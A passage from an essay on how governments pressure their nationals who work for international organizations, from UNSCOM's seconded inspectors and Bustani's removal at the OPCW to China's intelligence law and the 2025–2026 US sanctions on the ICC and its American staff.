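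The UN sent letters asserting his immunity and asking for his release, but the Turkish courts extended his detention, according to ABC News' *The European rights court rules Turkey's jailing of a UN judge*. In June 2017 a court sentenced him to seven and a half years for links to the coup. He was released on bail that year, but by April 2024 he was serving his sentence in a prison in Rize, on the Black Sea, according to AFP's *Top Europe rights court condemns Turkey over detention of UN judge* (2024).

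Unlike most officials, Akay could take his own government to an international court. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints by individuals against European states. On 23 April 2024, it ruled unanimously in *Aydın Sefa Akay v. Türkiye* (2024) that Türkiye had violated his right to liberty and his right to respect for his private life and home. The judges were not convinced by the Turkish courts' reasons for denying his immunity. They also stressed that the Secretary-General had not waived it and that the UN had not consented to the measures afterwards.

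Türkiye had declared a state of emergency after the coup attempt, which allows a government to suspend some rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. But emergency measures must be consistent with the state's other obligations under international law, and arresting and searching a judge with UN immunity was not. This limit may be the most useful part of the judgment for other officials, because governments are most likely to arrest people like Akay during an emergency.

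The judgment is now final, since the court's Grand Chamber declined to hear Türkiye's challenge. Niv (2025), in *The Immunity of International Judges in Their Home Countries*, considers it especially important at a time of American sanctions and Russian prosecutions against judges of the International Criminal Court. The judgment is of limited help to ordinary UN staff for two reasons. Akay had diplomatic immunity, so he did not have to prove that the charges concerned his official work, while an official with only functional immunity would. The judgment also came more than seven years after his arrest. In 2018, long before the judgment, the Secretary-General declined to reappoint him, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *On an International Judge’s Immunity*. Whatever the reason, that decision took a judge whom Türkiye distrusted off the bench.

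The largest wave of arrests has been in Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement, control the capital, Sanaa, and much of the north, where most Yemeni UN staff live. They are not the internationally recognized government, but they run the police and prisons there. They detained 13 UN employees in June 2024 and more in January 2025. A World Food Programme employee died in their custody in February 2025. After an Israeli air strike killed the Houthi prime minister in August 2025, the Houthis arrested dozens more. By early 2026 they were holding more than 70 UN staff, almost all Yemenis.

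Houthi officials accuse many of these people of spying for the United States and Israel, and argue that immunity does not cover espionage. They are right about the rule, as Poland was, but they have not let the UN test the accusations. The UN General Assembly decided in 1946 that immunity covers nearly all staff, including local hires who are not paid by the hour. The detained Yemenis are therefore entitled to much the same legal protection as foreign colleagues of the same rank. But the UN can fly foreign staff out, while local staff have their homes and families in the country and often cannot leave. The UN has little to bargain with except the aid their neighbours need.

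The Taliban found a way to interfere with UN staff in Afghanistan without prosecuting anyone. In April 2023 they banned Afghan women from working for the UN, four months after banning them from most other aid organizations. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the ban. Many of the women worked from home, and in September 2025 Taliban forces stopped them from entering UN compounds in Kabul.

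Immunity from legal process is largely irrelevant to the Taliban's ban on Afghan women working for the UN, because the Taliban were not charging the women over anything they had done in their jobs. The objection to the ban comes from the UN Charter, which opens UN posts to men and women equally (Article 8) and leaves appointments to the Secretary-General (Article 101). By deciding which Afghans could do UN jobs, the Taliban took a power over appointments that the Preparatory Commission had refused to give governments in 1945. Foreign women could still work for the UN, so the ban affected the people the Taliban controlled most.

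### Where immunity ends

A government that respects immunity can still pursue its nationals over private matters. Under UN staff rules, immunity is "no excuse" for breaking local laws or leaving debts unpaid. This is fair in a case like Kozul-Wright's. But if a government uses a genuine private offence to punish an official for his work, the Secretary-General will have no good reason to object.

Some states, including the United States, have made reservations that limit the exemptions from tax and military service. Most of the reservations the Court listed in Mazilu's case did the same, so officials in neighbouring offices can have different exemptions.

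The biggest gaps in this protection concern passports and families. Section 22 protects experts on their journeys for the UN, but it does not expressly oblige their own state to let them leave. The Court might have inferred such a duty from Mazilu's right to work independently, since it said he was entitled to make any contacts he needed to prepare and present his report. But nobody asked it to apply that right to his travel permit. It also did not rule on the pressure he said his family faced, and they had no mission of their own for Section 22 to protect.

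The Convention binds only the states that have joined it. It had 124 parties when the Court decided Mazilu's case and 137 by 1998. The United States did not join until 1970, so during the investigations of the 1950s, American staff who wanted immunity from their own authorities had to rely on the general words of the Charter and on a 1945 US statute, which Congress could have repealed at any time.

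## Arms inspectors and other staff on loan since 1991

Few people know how to find a hidden nerve-gas plant, and most of those who do have worked on such weapons for a government. Much of what they know is secret. An arms inspectorate therefore depends on governments for its experts and for much of its information. The quickest way to get experts is to borrow them, with each staying on their government's payroll. The 1946 Convention can give a borrowed inspector immunity as an expert on mission, but a government that lends him free of charge still has the same financial hold over him that Moscow had over Soviet officials through salary kickbacks.

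The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In a later planning document, the United Nations (2000) acknowledged that UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments seconded and paid. According to RFE/RL, experts from industrial countries with advanced weapons dominated the commission. This was hard to avoid because those countries had the experts, but they included the United States and Britain, which bombed Iraq in December 1998.

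### The 1997 limits on free staff

Other parts of the UN also used people whom governments supplied free, called gratis personnel. At the end of October 1996 the UN had 442 of them outside its traditional schemes, including 112 who worked for UNSCOM. Many of the others had arrived as peacekeeping grew. In the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*, a UN spokesman said the organization had lacked the people to manage 80,000 troops in 18 places, so governments sent experts, many of them military.

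The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, objected that governments paid the staff they lent and gave them instructions. It did not want these staff in any decision-making post. Jobs were also at stake, because poor countries often cannot lend the UN military officers as rich countries easily can.

The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), a resolution that passed without a vote, allowed the Secretary-General to accept such people in only two cases. They could supply very specialized expertise that the UN lacked, or they could help temporarily with a new or expanded task. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999) turned this into detailed rules:

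- The UN has to tell all member states what help it needs, so that any of them can offer someone.
- A specialist may come for up to a year at first, and only for work that the UN does not need continuously.
- Free staff may not supervise UN staff, apart from those who directly support them.
- They must promise to take no instructions from any government, including the one that pays them.
- They may not take a post in the Secretariat until six months after they leave.

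These rules limited how many people governments could lend, but a government kept much of its hold over each person it lent. It still paid the whole salary and could end the loan on one month's notice. The six-month rule prevented governments from using free staff to get their people into regular posts. But it also prevented someone who fell out with his government from moving straight onto the UN's payroll, as Vladimir Yakimetz had sought to do in 1983.

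Some Western governments worried about losing good people. In April 1998 the United States warned the UN against rapidly phasing out the officers lent free of charge to peacekeeping, where the UN planned to open 106 posts to general recruitment (United Nations 1998). In May Canada told the UN that replacements should be ready before these officers left (United Nations 1998). The UN still finished the phase-out in peacekeeping on time.

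The reformed rules of 1999 did not apply to UNSCOM, the part of the UN where divided loyalties could do the most damage. UNSCOM had its own staffing arrangement, dating from April 1991.

### American intelligence and UNSCOM

In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to learn about Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for the December air strikes. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration then confirmed it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. According to The Washington Post, the administration gave the parts about banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest.

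American officials replied that UN resolutions called for this kind of help, and that Iraq was to blame for having the same services guard both the weapons and the regime. The second point is fair, because anyone searching for the weapons had to study the people hiding them and would inevitably learn something about how they protected Saddam. But UNSCOM had let a member state that was about to bomb Iraq collect far more than disarmament required.

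A report in The Washington Post on 2 March was worse for UNSCOM. In 1996 UNSCOM had wanted to send pictures from its cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the Post reported that the American technicians who installed the equipment hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with its mandate. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the technicians were intelligence operatives, and that at least two others whom the United States lent to run the cameras worked for the CIA.

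The Post relied on unnamed American officials. The White House would not discuss whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM, and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and Kofi Annan all denied knowing of the operation, which is consistent with the Post's account. Some of the claims by Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned in 1998, have less support. He said that nine CIA officials were in Iraq on an inspection team during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have organized the coup. According to The New York Times, he did not offer proof of everything he alleged.

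If the Post was right, the technicians gave UNSCOM the camera system it had asked for and used the same equipment to spy for their own government. A supervisor who checked only whether the cameras worked would have found nothing wrong.

### UN employees at UNMOVIC

The Security Council had already appointed a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to consider how inspections in Iraq could resume. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. In March 1999 the panel advised the United Nations to employ more inspectors directly, use fewer staff lent free by governments, and accept intelligence from governments without giving any back.

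On 17 December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999). The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* described the new staff as international civil servants subject to Article 100. The organizational plan of April 2000 set out what this would mean:

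- The UN would pay the staff and employ them under its own conditions.
- Outside specialists would train with UNMOVIC, go on a list, and receive UN contracts whenever it called on them.
- UNMOVIC would take free experts only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval.
- Only the chairman and one small office would receive intelligence from governments. They could ask questions about it and explain what they needed, but could not supply intelligence in return.

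UNMOVIC also had its own funding, a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, according to its *Basic facts*. Home governments therefore did not pay its staff directly and could not cut its funding by withholding contributions.

Direct recruitment weakened the home governments' position. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that "as far as we are aware" seven British nationals worked full-time for UNMOVIC (Hansard (2002)). He added that UNMOVIC did not have to tell Britain whom it intended to hire. Under the American loyalty programme, by contrast, the UN had sent Washington the name of every American candidate.

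But a UN contract does not prevent spying, as the Soviet librarian Anatoliy Andreyev had shown. UNMOVIC also still expected governments to help supply its equipment, which is how the antennas had reportedly got into UNSCOM's system. Because UNMOVIC was temporary, its inspectors would eventually need other jobs, in many cases probably with the governments that employed most people in their field.

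The new staffing rules also contributed to a loss of experienced staff, though they were not the main cause. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, but inspectors had been out of Iraq since December 1998, and lent experts with nothing to inspect would probably have gone home anyway. The staff who remained on government contracts had to compete with outsiders for the new posts, although the plan acknowledged that they had valuable knowledge to pass on.

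UNMOVIC's later record suggests that it could manage without borrowed staff. Its inspectors worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American invasion in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. American search teams later found none either, despite having far more people and free access.

### Studies of seconded officials

UNMOVIC's designers assumed that an inspector's behaviour depends partly on who employs him. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is a good place to test this because it borrows many national officials, whose governments keep paying them. For *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former seconded experts. They found that the experts acted mainly as members of their department, specialists in their field and servants of the Commission while in Brussels.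 The Commission's influence on them largely disappeared after they went home.

This is encouraging, but the study relied on what officials said about themselves, and someone who takes instructions from home is unlikely to admit it in a survey. The stakes were also much lower than in Iraq, since an expert drafting a rule on food labels may never have to choose between their two employers.

Gehring and Schneider (2018), in *Towards the Greater Good?*, compared countries' shares of the EU budget when they did and did not supply the Commissioner for Agriculture. Holding the post raised a country's share by about one percentage point, or 850 million euros a year. Commissioners also promise to take no instructions from any government, but this evidently did not remove the effect of nationality. The result may not apply to ordinary staff, because commissioners are politicians nominated by governments.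 It also does not prove that any government exerted pressure, since a commissioner may simply know his own country's farmers best.

### The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate

UNSCOM and UNMOVIC each dealt with one country for a few years. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which opened in The Hague in 1997, inspect many countries permanently and employ their own inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, bans the organisation's Director-General, inspectors and other staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government. The IAEA's Statute has a similar rule.

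Both organizations also impose secrecy on their staff, since an inspector's home government might want to know what he has seen in a foreign factory. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn at work. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If a staff member seriously breaks the rules, the Director-General may waive his immunity so that a national court can try him. Secrecy rules also give an inspector a good reason not to answer when officials at home ask about a trip.

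The two inspectorates normally send inspectors out in teams of mixed nationality. A government that wants a false finding then has to influence more than its own national, and colleagues may notice if one inspector ignores evidence or asks about things outside the inspection. But mixed teams would not necessarily have uncovered the antennas in Iraq, because finding them required technical knowledge.

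Limits on length of service are harder to defend. The OPCW normally limits staff to seven years, and the IAEA's Statute requires it to keep permanent staff to a minimum. Turnover brings in people with recent technical experience and spreads posts among countries, but inspectors also have to think about their next employer, which may be the government that trained them. Soviet officials were in a similar position, although the OPCW's limit applies whether or not a government likes an inspector's work. The ILO Tribunal dismissed a challenge to the OPCW's policy, according to the Law Office of Laurence C. Fauth's *ILOAT 103rd Session Semi Annual Review* (2008).

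Countries under inspection may refuse particular inspectors. Under its standard agreement, the IAEA needs a state's consent to each inspector it assigns there, and its Board can consider repeated refusals that obstruct inspections. A member of the OPCW has 30 days to reject a name on the list of inspectors, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection. Countries can use this power to keep out inspectors they suspect of spying, and UNSCOM's history shows why a government might want it. They can also use it to exclude inspectors who are too effective. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. According to the agency, they made up about a third of its core group there.

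### The removal of José Bustani

Inspectors under pressure from home need a Director-General who will support them. The OPCW's first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. Member states renewed his term by acclamation in May 2000, a year before it ended. He later said that a member state, which he did not name, had tried and failed to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report.

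By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani to leave his post. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington first asked Brazil, Bustani's home government, to help remove him quietly. Celso Lafer, then Brazil's foreign minister, recalled in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that Secretary of State Colin Powell told him some people in the administration did not want Bustani to stay. Brazil supported Bustani instead. John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, also visited Bustani in The Hague. Bustani remembered being given 24 hours to resign, while Bolton remembered offering him "a gracious and dignified exit".

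In March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. Only 17 of its 41 members voted in favour, short of the required two thirds. The United States then called a special session of all member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Only votes for and against counted, so a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough to remove him.

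Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Diplomats said the United States also warned that Japan and others might stop paying. Bustani thought the organization could have collapsed, since the United States and Japan supplied almost half its money. Bob Rigg, who resigned from the OPCW in protest at the dismissal, pointed out that the organization had no significant financial reserves.

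The American complaints about Bustani's management had some basis. The OPCW could afford only 55 per cent of the inspections it had planned for that year, and the United States accused him of mismanaging money, demoralizing the staff and ignoring the Executive Council. Bustani blamed an inadequate budget that Washington had imposed. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes a more neutral judge, Trevor Findlay, who directed a verification research centre in London. Findlay called the American campaign "ham fisted" and partly blamed unpaid American dues for the OPCW's condition, but also thought its management and transparency left "a lot to be desired".

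Bustani said he was really removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors would then have looked for the weapons that the Bush administration was using to justify an invasion, and he believed they would have found none. Bolton replied in 2013 that Bustani had made this argument only after the invasion. That is wrong, because Disarmament Diplomacy quotes a State Department official ridiculing it in March 2002, a year before the war. Bolton's own office complained that month that Bustani was seeking an "inappropriate role" in Iraq, according to the Sun Journal. Iraq was therefore one of the American grievances, though it is uncertain whether Bustani would have kept his job without it.

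Bustani took his case to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal. The OPCW argued that the Tribunal had no power to hear it because he was not a staff member and his dismissal was a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the Director-General was an international civil servant like his staff, and that ending his contract early was an administrative decision even if the motives were political.

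The Tribunal then set the dismissal aside. It held that member states could not remove a Director-General whenever they liked, because this would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify removal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard his defence. The special session had given him no such hearing and cited only a vague "lack of confidence". The Tribunal had already ruled, in Rosescu's case, against an executive head who gave in to a government, and it now ruled against the member states for doing the same.

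The usual objection is that an executive head needs the confidence of the states he serves. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, notes that the head is more than an employee. An organization whose members no longer trust its head may indeed be unable to function. The judgment deals with this reasonably well, because states can still decline to renew his term, or remove him earlier if they prove serious misconduct. They only have to tolerate a head they dislike for a few years, as they would a judge.

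Bustani received his lost salary up to May 2005, when his term would have ended, along with 50,000 euros in damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had asked for a million euros in damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's programme for developing countries. He did not ask for his job back, and the OPCW had chosen his successor within about two months of his dismissal. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, so all its members bore the cost, including those that had voted for him.

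Bustani returned to the Brazilian foreign service and later became ambassador to France. Because his government supported him, his tie to a national service gave him a job to return to, whereas the same kind of tie had made Soviet officials dependent on their government. An executive head whose own government wanted him out would have had to risk both his international post and his national career to protect an inspector.

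## Chinese and American pressure on their nationals, 2017–2026

In 2018, China detained Meng Hongwei, a Chinese national, while he was president of Interpol, the international police organization. By then China also had a law that many foreign governments interpreted as requiring every Chinese citizen to help its intelligence services. The United States threatened Americans with prison for working with the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States has never joined the court.

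### Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law

China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Under Article 7, every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and must keep secret whatever they learn about it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask citizens for necessary help, and Article 10 lets them work both in China and abroad.

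Article 7 has no territorial limit, so on a plain reading it covers Chinese citizens working in Geneva as well as those in China. China's criminal code also applies to citizens abroad. It lets prosecutors overlook minor offences committed in another country, unless the offender is a state employee. An official on secondment from a Chinese ministry would therefore face greater legal risk than a Chinese national the UN had recruited independently.

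The Chinese government rejects this reading. In 2019 its foreign ministry told critics to read the law as a whole, and pointed to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals. That March, Premier Li Keqiang said China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not. He was answering a question about companies, because the dispute was mostly about Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer. He did not address Chinese citizens at international organizations.

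The penalties give the government's side some support. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct intelligence work, with a warning or up to 15 days' detention unless the obstruction is itself a crime. It does not mention people who decline to help. But the Chinese authorities would decide whether a polite refusal counts as obstruction, which weakens the defence. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, made this point in 2019 about a Beijing law firm's legal opinion for Huawei. He argued that the statute's wording mattered little if nobody could realistically go to court to resist a demand from the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreigners have read too much into Article 7, but he also doubts that the authorities depend on it.

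Clarke and Daum seem right that the text of Article 7 is not what matters most. Laws of 2014 and 2015 already required Chinese citizens to help with counter-espionage investigations and national security work. A Chinese official who expects to return to China, or whose parents live there, has reason to comply with a request whatever Article 7 means. China is not publicly known to have punished a UN official for refusing a request, but such a case would probably stay secret because Article 7 requires silence.

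The law conflicts with the UN oath if an intelligence agency uses it to ask for UN documents. China joined the 1946 Convention in 1979 and made a reservation only to Section 30, on disputes. Chinese UN officials can therefore claim functional immunity against China under the International Court of Justice's reasoning in the Mazilu case. But immunity would help only an official who was prepared to refuse the request.

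### The detention of Meng Hongwei

Meng was a vice-minister of public security when Interpol's member states elected him president in November 2016, and he kept his post in Beijing. The presidency is part-time and unpaid. The president chairs the executive committee, while a Secretary General runs the staff in Lyon. Interpol's constitution has its own version of Article 100, under which member states undertake not to influence the Secretary General and the staff in their work, but that undertaking does not mention the president.

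In late September 2018 Meng flew from France to China. His wife, Grace Meng, received a message telling her to wait for his call, followed by a picture of a knife. In early October she reported him missing to the French police. Interpol asked China where he was. On 7 October China's anti-corruption authorities announced that they were investigating him, and Interpol received his resignation, effective immediately, the same day.

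China's Ministry of Public Security said Meng had taken bribes, and in March 2019 the Communist Party expelled him, accusing him of abusing his power, spending public money extravagantly and refusing to carry out party decisions. At his trial in Tianjin that June, he admitted to taking bribes worth about 14.5 million yuan ($2.1 million) between 2005 and 2017. In January 2020 the court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison. Grace Meng, who received asylum in France, calls the case political persecution.

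The bribery charges may well be true. China's anti-corruption campaign has punished many senior police officials, and the charges mostly cover years before Meng's election. But he confessed in custody, Chinese courts acquit almost nobody, and the complaint that he had disobeyed party decisions is not about corruption. Nothing in the public record shows that China punished him for anything he did at Interpol. In February 2018, during his presidency, Interpol cancelled its wanted notice for Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur activist whom China had been pursuing for years. An independent commission handles such requests, so linking the cancellation to Meng's punishment would be a guess.

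Interpol's response is more troubling. Its Secretary General, Jürgen Stock, said a month later that he had had no reason to suspect the resignation was forced. But when it arrived, China had already held Meng for over a week without telling the organization he led. The League had likewise let Giuseppe Rocca go in 1927 after he signed a resignation under pressure. Stock could have declined to treat Meng's letter as valid until someone from Interpol had spoken to him alone. Interpol is outside the UN system, so the 1946 Convention did not cover Meng, and Interpol had no immunity of its own to assert against China over bribes he took as a Chinese vice-minister.

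### Wu Hongbo's television interview

Isa also figures in the clearest public statement by a senior Chinese official about divided loyalty. Wu Hongbo, a former ambassador to Germany, was the UN's Under-Secretary-General for economic and social affairs from 2012 to 2017. In April 2017, UN security guards escorted Isa out of UN headquarters, where he had come for a forum on indigenous peoples that Wu's department organized. In December 2018, Wu told an audience on China's state television that he had ordered Isa's removal. He presented it as an example of how a Chinese diplomat at the UN should behave, and said that China's interests must be defended without question when its sovereignty and security were involved.

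China's case rests on its claim that Isa is a terrorist. Its Ministry of Public Security listed him as one in 2003, and Interpol's wanted notice for him was still in force at the time of the forum. Isa, a German citizen, denies any link to terrorism. If Wu had said that he acted on the notice to protect the people in the building, he would have been hard to fault under the UN oath, but he explained the decision in terms of China's interests rather than the UN's.

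Nobody has shown that Beijing told Wu to do it, and he hardly needed instructions. He had spent his career in the Chinese foreign service, and two years after leaving the UN he became the government's special representative for European affairs. Chinese diplomats have held his UN post continuously since 2007, much as the Soviet Union once kept certain posts for its nationals. The UN could not discipline Wu after he had retired. The Chinese government's own broadcaster had shown the interview, and the government gave no sign of embarrassment.

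### How Executive Order 14203 reaches American staff

President Trump signed Executive Order 14203, *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (White House, 2025), on 6 February 2025. The order invokes the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president freeze assets and ban transactions after declaring a national emergency. The implementing regulations from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, describe the emergency as any effort by the ICC to investigate, arrest, detain or prosecute "protected persons". These are Americans, and citizens of allied countries such as Israel that have not accepted the court's jurisdiction.

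Under the order, the Secretary of State can put a foreigner who takes part in such an investigation on the sanctions list. The foreigner then loses access to any property in the United States and, in practice, to many banks elsewhere. Americans do not go on the list, but they may not provide services to anyone who is on it, or accept services or money from that person. An American who wilfully breaks this ban can go to prison for up to 20 years and be fined up to $1 million.

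The first person on the list was Karim Khan, then the ICC's prosecutor. An American lawyer in his office who drafted a memorandum for him, or prepared evidence for a trial conducted in his name, was arguably providing him with a service. It made no difference whether the case concerned Israel or Sudan, because the ban depends on who receives the service. The lawyer's ordinary duties could therefore be a crime in the United States.

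By August 2026 the United States had expanded its sanctions to 13 people at the court, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*: Khan, both deputy prosecutors, nine judges and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer. (Human Rights First (2026) also gives a total of 13 but includes ten judges, apparently because it wrongly counts Seye as one.) The court's member states removed Khan in July 2026 after a disciplinary process over alleged misconduct, but this did not help his American staff because the deputies who took over were also under sanctions. The nine judges included the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, so Americans in other parts of the court now also had a sanctioned superior.

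In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that American employees of the International Criminal Court had been warned that they risked arrest if they travelled to the United States. Six senior officials had already left the court over the sanctions. Soviet officials at the UN and Yemenis in Sanaa were similarly exposed to their governments, because they lived under their control or would have to return. The Americans in The Hague were safe as long as they stayed out of the United States, which meant not visiting parents or children who lived there.

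### Iverson, Rona and Smith

Eric Iverson was the first of these employees to go to court. He was an American army veteran who had worked as an ICC prosecutor since 2010 and led the investigations in Darfur, including the genocide case against Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir. The American government had supported that work for two decades. In May 2025 the advocacy group Human Rights First sued on his behalf in Washington. Just over a week later the Treasury gave him a licence to continue, and the case ended without a ruling.

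The licence solved Iverson's problem but did not establish that he had a right to do his job. Washington can license one American to work on Sudan and refuse a licence to another who works on Gaza or Afghanistan, which in effect gives it a say in which cases Americans handle at the court. In 1945, the Preparatory Commission had refused to give governments a milder version of this power.

The Treasury also granted a licence to the Association of International Criminal Law Prosecutors, whose lawyers had applied in April 2025. OFAC's *License No. ICC-EO14203-1370890-1* allows the association's members a fairly broad range of dealings with the court and expires on 30 June 2027. This licence may have ended Iverson's case. A commentary published with the licence suggests that the Treasury authorized these dealings only "to the extent authorization is required" because it knew the courts might find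 that the members needed no permission.

Two courts soon said something similar in cases brought by Americans who advised the ICC from outside. On 18 July 2025, Judge Nancy Torresen in Maine ruled for two human rights advocates in *Smith v. Trump*. She found that the ban on speech-based services to the prosecutor's office probably violated the First Amendment because it restricted substantially more speech than any security interest could justify. Her injunction was preliminary, and the case was still open in August 2026.

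*Rona v. Trump*, brought by the law professors Gabor Rona and Lisa Davis, went further. Davis had advised the prosecutor on gender persecution, and stopped for months because she feared prosecution. She also wrote the Just Security article, so she is not a neutral source on the litigation. On 30 July Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, held that the order restricted speech based on its content. American courts presume that such restrictions are unconstitutional unless the government can justify them, and Furman found that the government had not produced the evidence to do so. He noted that the order repeated "the exact language" of a 2020 order that another court had found likely to be unconstitutional. The first Trump administration did not appeal that ruling, and President Biden revoked the 2020 order in 2021.

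Furman permanently barred the government from enforcing the order against Rona and Davis, but his ruling protected no one else. Torresen's injunction also covered only the plaintiffs. In 1986 Judge Troutman had forbidden the government to enforce the loyalty order against anyone, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court sharply restricted injunctions that protect people who are not parties to a case. An American on the ICC's staff who wanted the same protection as Rona therefore had to file a lawsuit under his or her own name against the government that might prosecute them.

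Such a person might also have a weaker case, because the two rulings concern services that consist of speech, such as expert analysis, training and advocacy. A trial lawyer's work is fairly close to this. It is much harder to argue that the First Amendment protects an American who runs the court's payroll or maintains its computers, although the threatened sentence is the same.

Several later suits challenge the order more broadly. Three sanctioned judges, from Canada, Uganda and Benin, sued in June 2026. They argue that there is no genuine emergency and describe the sanctions as "tantamount to the financial death penalty". On 11 August Human Rights Watch and three other American organizations asked a New York court to strike down the whole system, which would help every American employee of the International Criminal Court. The judges' case is harder because they are foreigners. In May the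 American husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, an Italian UN special rapporteur, won an injunction against her listing, but an appeals court suspended it. Two of the appeal judges suggested that the First Amendment might not protect what a foreigner says abroad.

### The sanctions on the court itself

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the ICC itself on the sanctions list. The listing freezes all the court's property that is in the United States or held by Americans anywhere. The short entry appears in OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), after an unrelated fine on a freight company. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a summary by a sanctions specialist, adds that the State Department relied on the part of the order about people who directly engage in the forbidden investigations.

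Until October, an American employee could argue that he worked in a section of the court with no sanctioned person above him. Sanctioning the court itself removed this last distinction among American employees, because every job there became a service to a sanctioned body and every salary a payment from one.

The ban does not apply in full at once. Quell (2026), in *Trump administration imposes sweeping sanctions on International Criminal Court*, reported that American companies and individuals have six months to wind down their business with the court, which takes them to early April 2027. After the listing of Akane and Seye in August, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) had allowed only about 30 days. The Treasury issued four general licences with the October notice, which apply to everyone who meets their terms:

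- General License 13 covers "certain transactions" with the court, and presumably contains the six-month period.
- General License 14 covers some telecommunications and business software.
- General License 15 covers pension payments, which matters to Americans who have retired from the court.
- General License 16 covers certain transactions related to some of the court's detainees.

None of the four titles mentions employment. DAWN (2026), an American human rights group that is suing over the order, infers that the government means to prohibit everything else, including the processing of salaries. On this point its reading follows from the order's terms, at least once the six months are over, although DAWN has an interest in a wide reading because it must persuade a judge that the order does a lot of harm.

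A small minority of the court's roughly 900 staff are American, though the exact number is uncertain. Unless the rules change, by April each American must resign, apply for an individual licence, or ask an American court for an injunction like Rona's. Members of the prosecutors' association may be able to rely on its licence until the end of June, if its terms still apply now that the court itself is on the list. The US government regards staying without a licence or an injunction as a crime. The Netherlands would be unlikely to extradite someone for it, since extradition normally requires an offence in both countries and working for the ICC is not a crime there, so the practical penalty would be exile from the United States.

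### Washington's reasons and the court's reply

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in October that Americans "are not subject to the jurisdiction of this fake ICC" and that the sanctions would cripple its ability to act against the United States. According to AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026), he promised to dismantle the court "piece by piece, until Americans are threatened no longer". In July he had begun a diplomatic campaign to persuade other governments to leave the court, and at least five reportedly agreed.

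EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) sets out the serious legal objection behind the rhetoric. International courts can normally judge a state only with its consent. The United States did not join the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, yet Article 12 lets the court try an American for a crime committed on the territory of a member state. The United States considers its forces especially exposed because they operate in so many countries.

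The usual answer to this objection is that a state may already try foreigners for crimes on its own soil. If Afghanistan can prosecute an American soldier for a murder in Kabul, it is not obvious why it could not pass that power to an international court. This answer seems stronger to me than the objection, though reasonable lawyers disagree. Even if the objection is right, it justifies at most refusing to cooperate with cases against Americans and their allies. It does not justify exposing an American to prison for prosecuting Sudanese militia leaders.

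The court called the October sanctions "an attempt to obstruct the course of justice". Akane said the court would carry on with its mandate and asked its member states for support. Canada, Denmark, Germany, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain said in a joint statement that they strongly disagreed with the United States.

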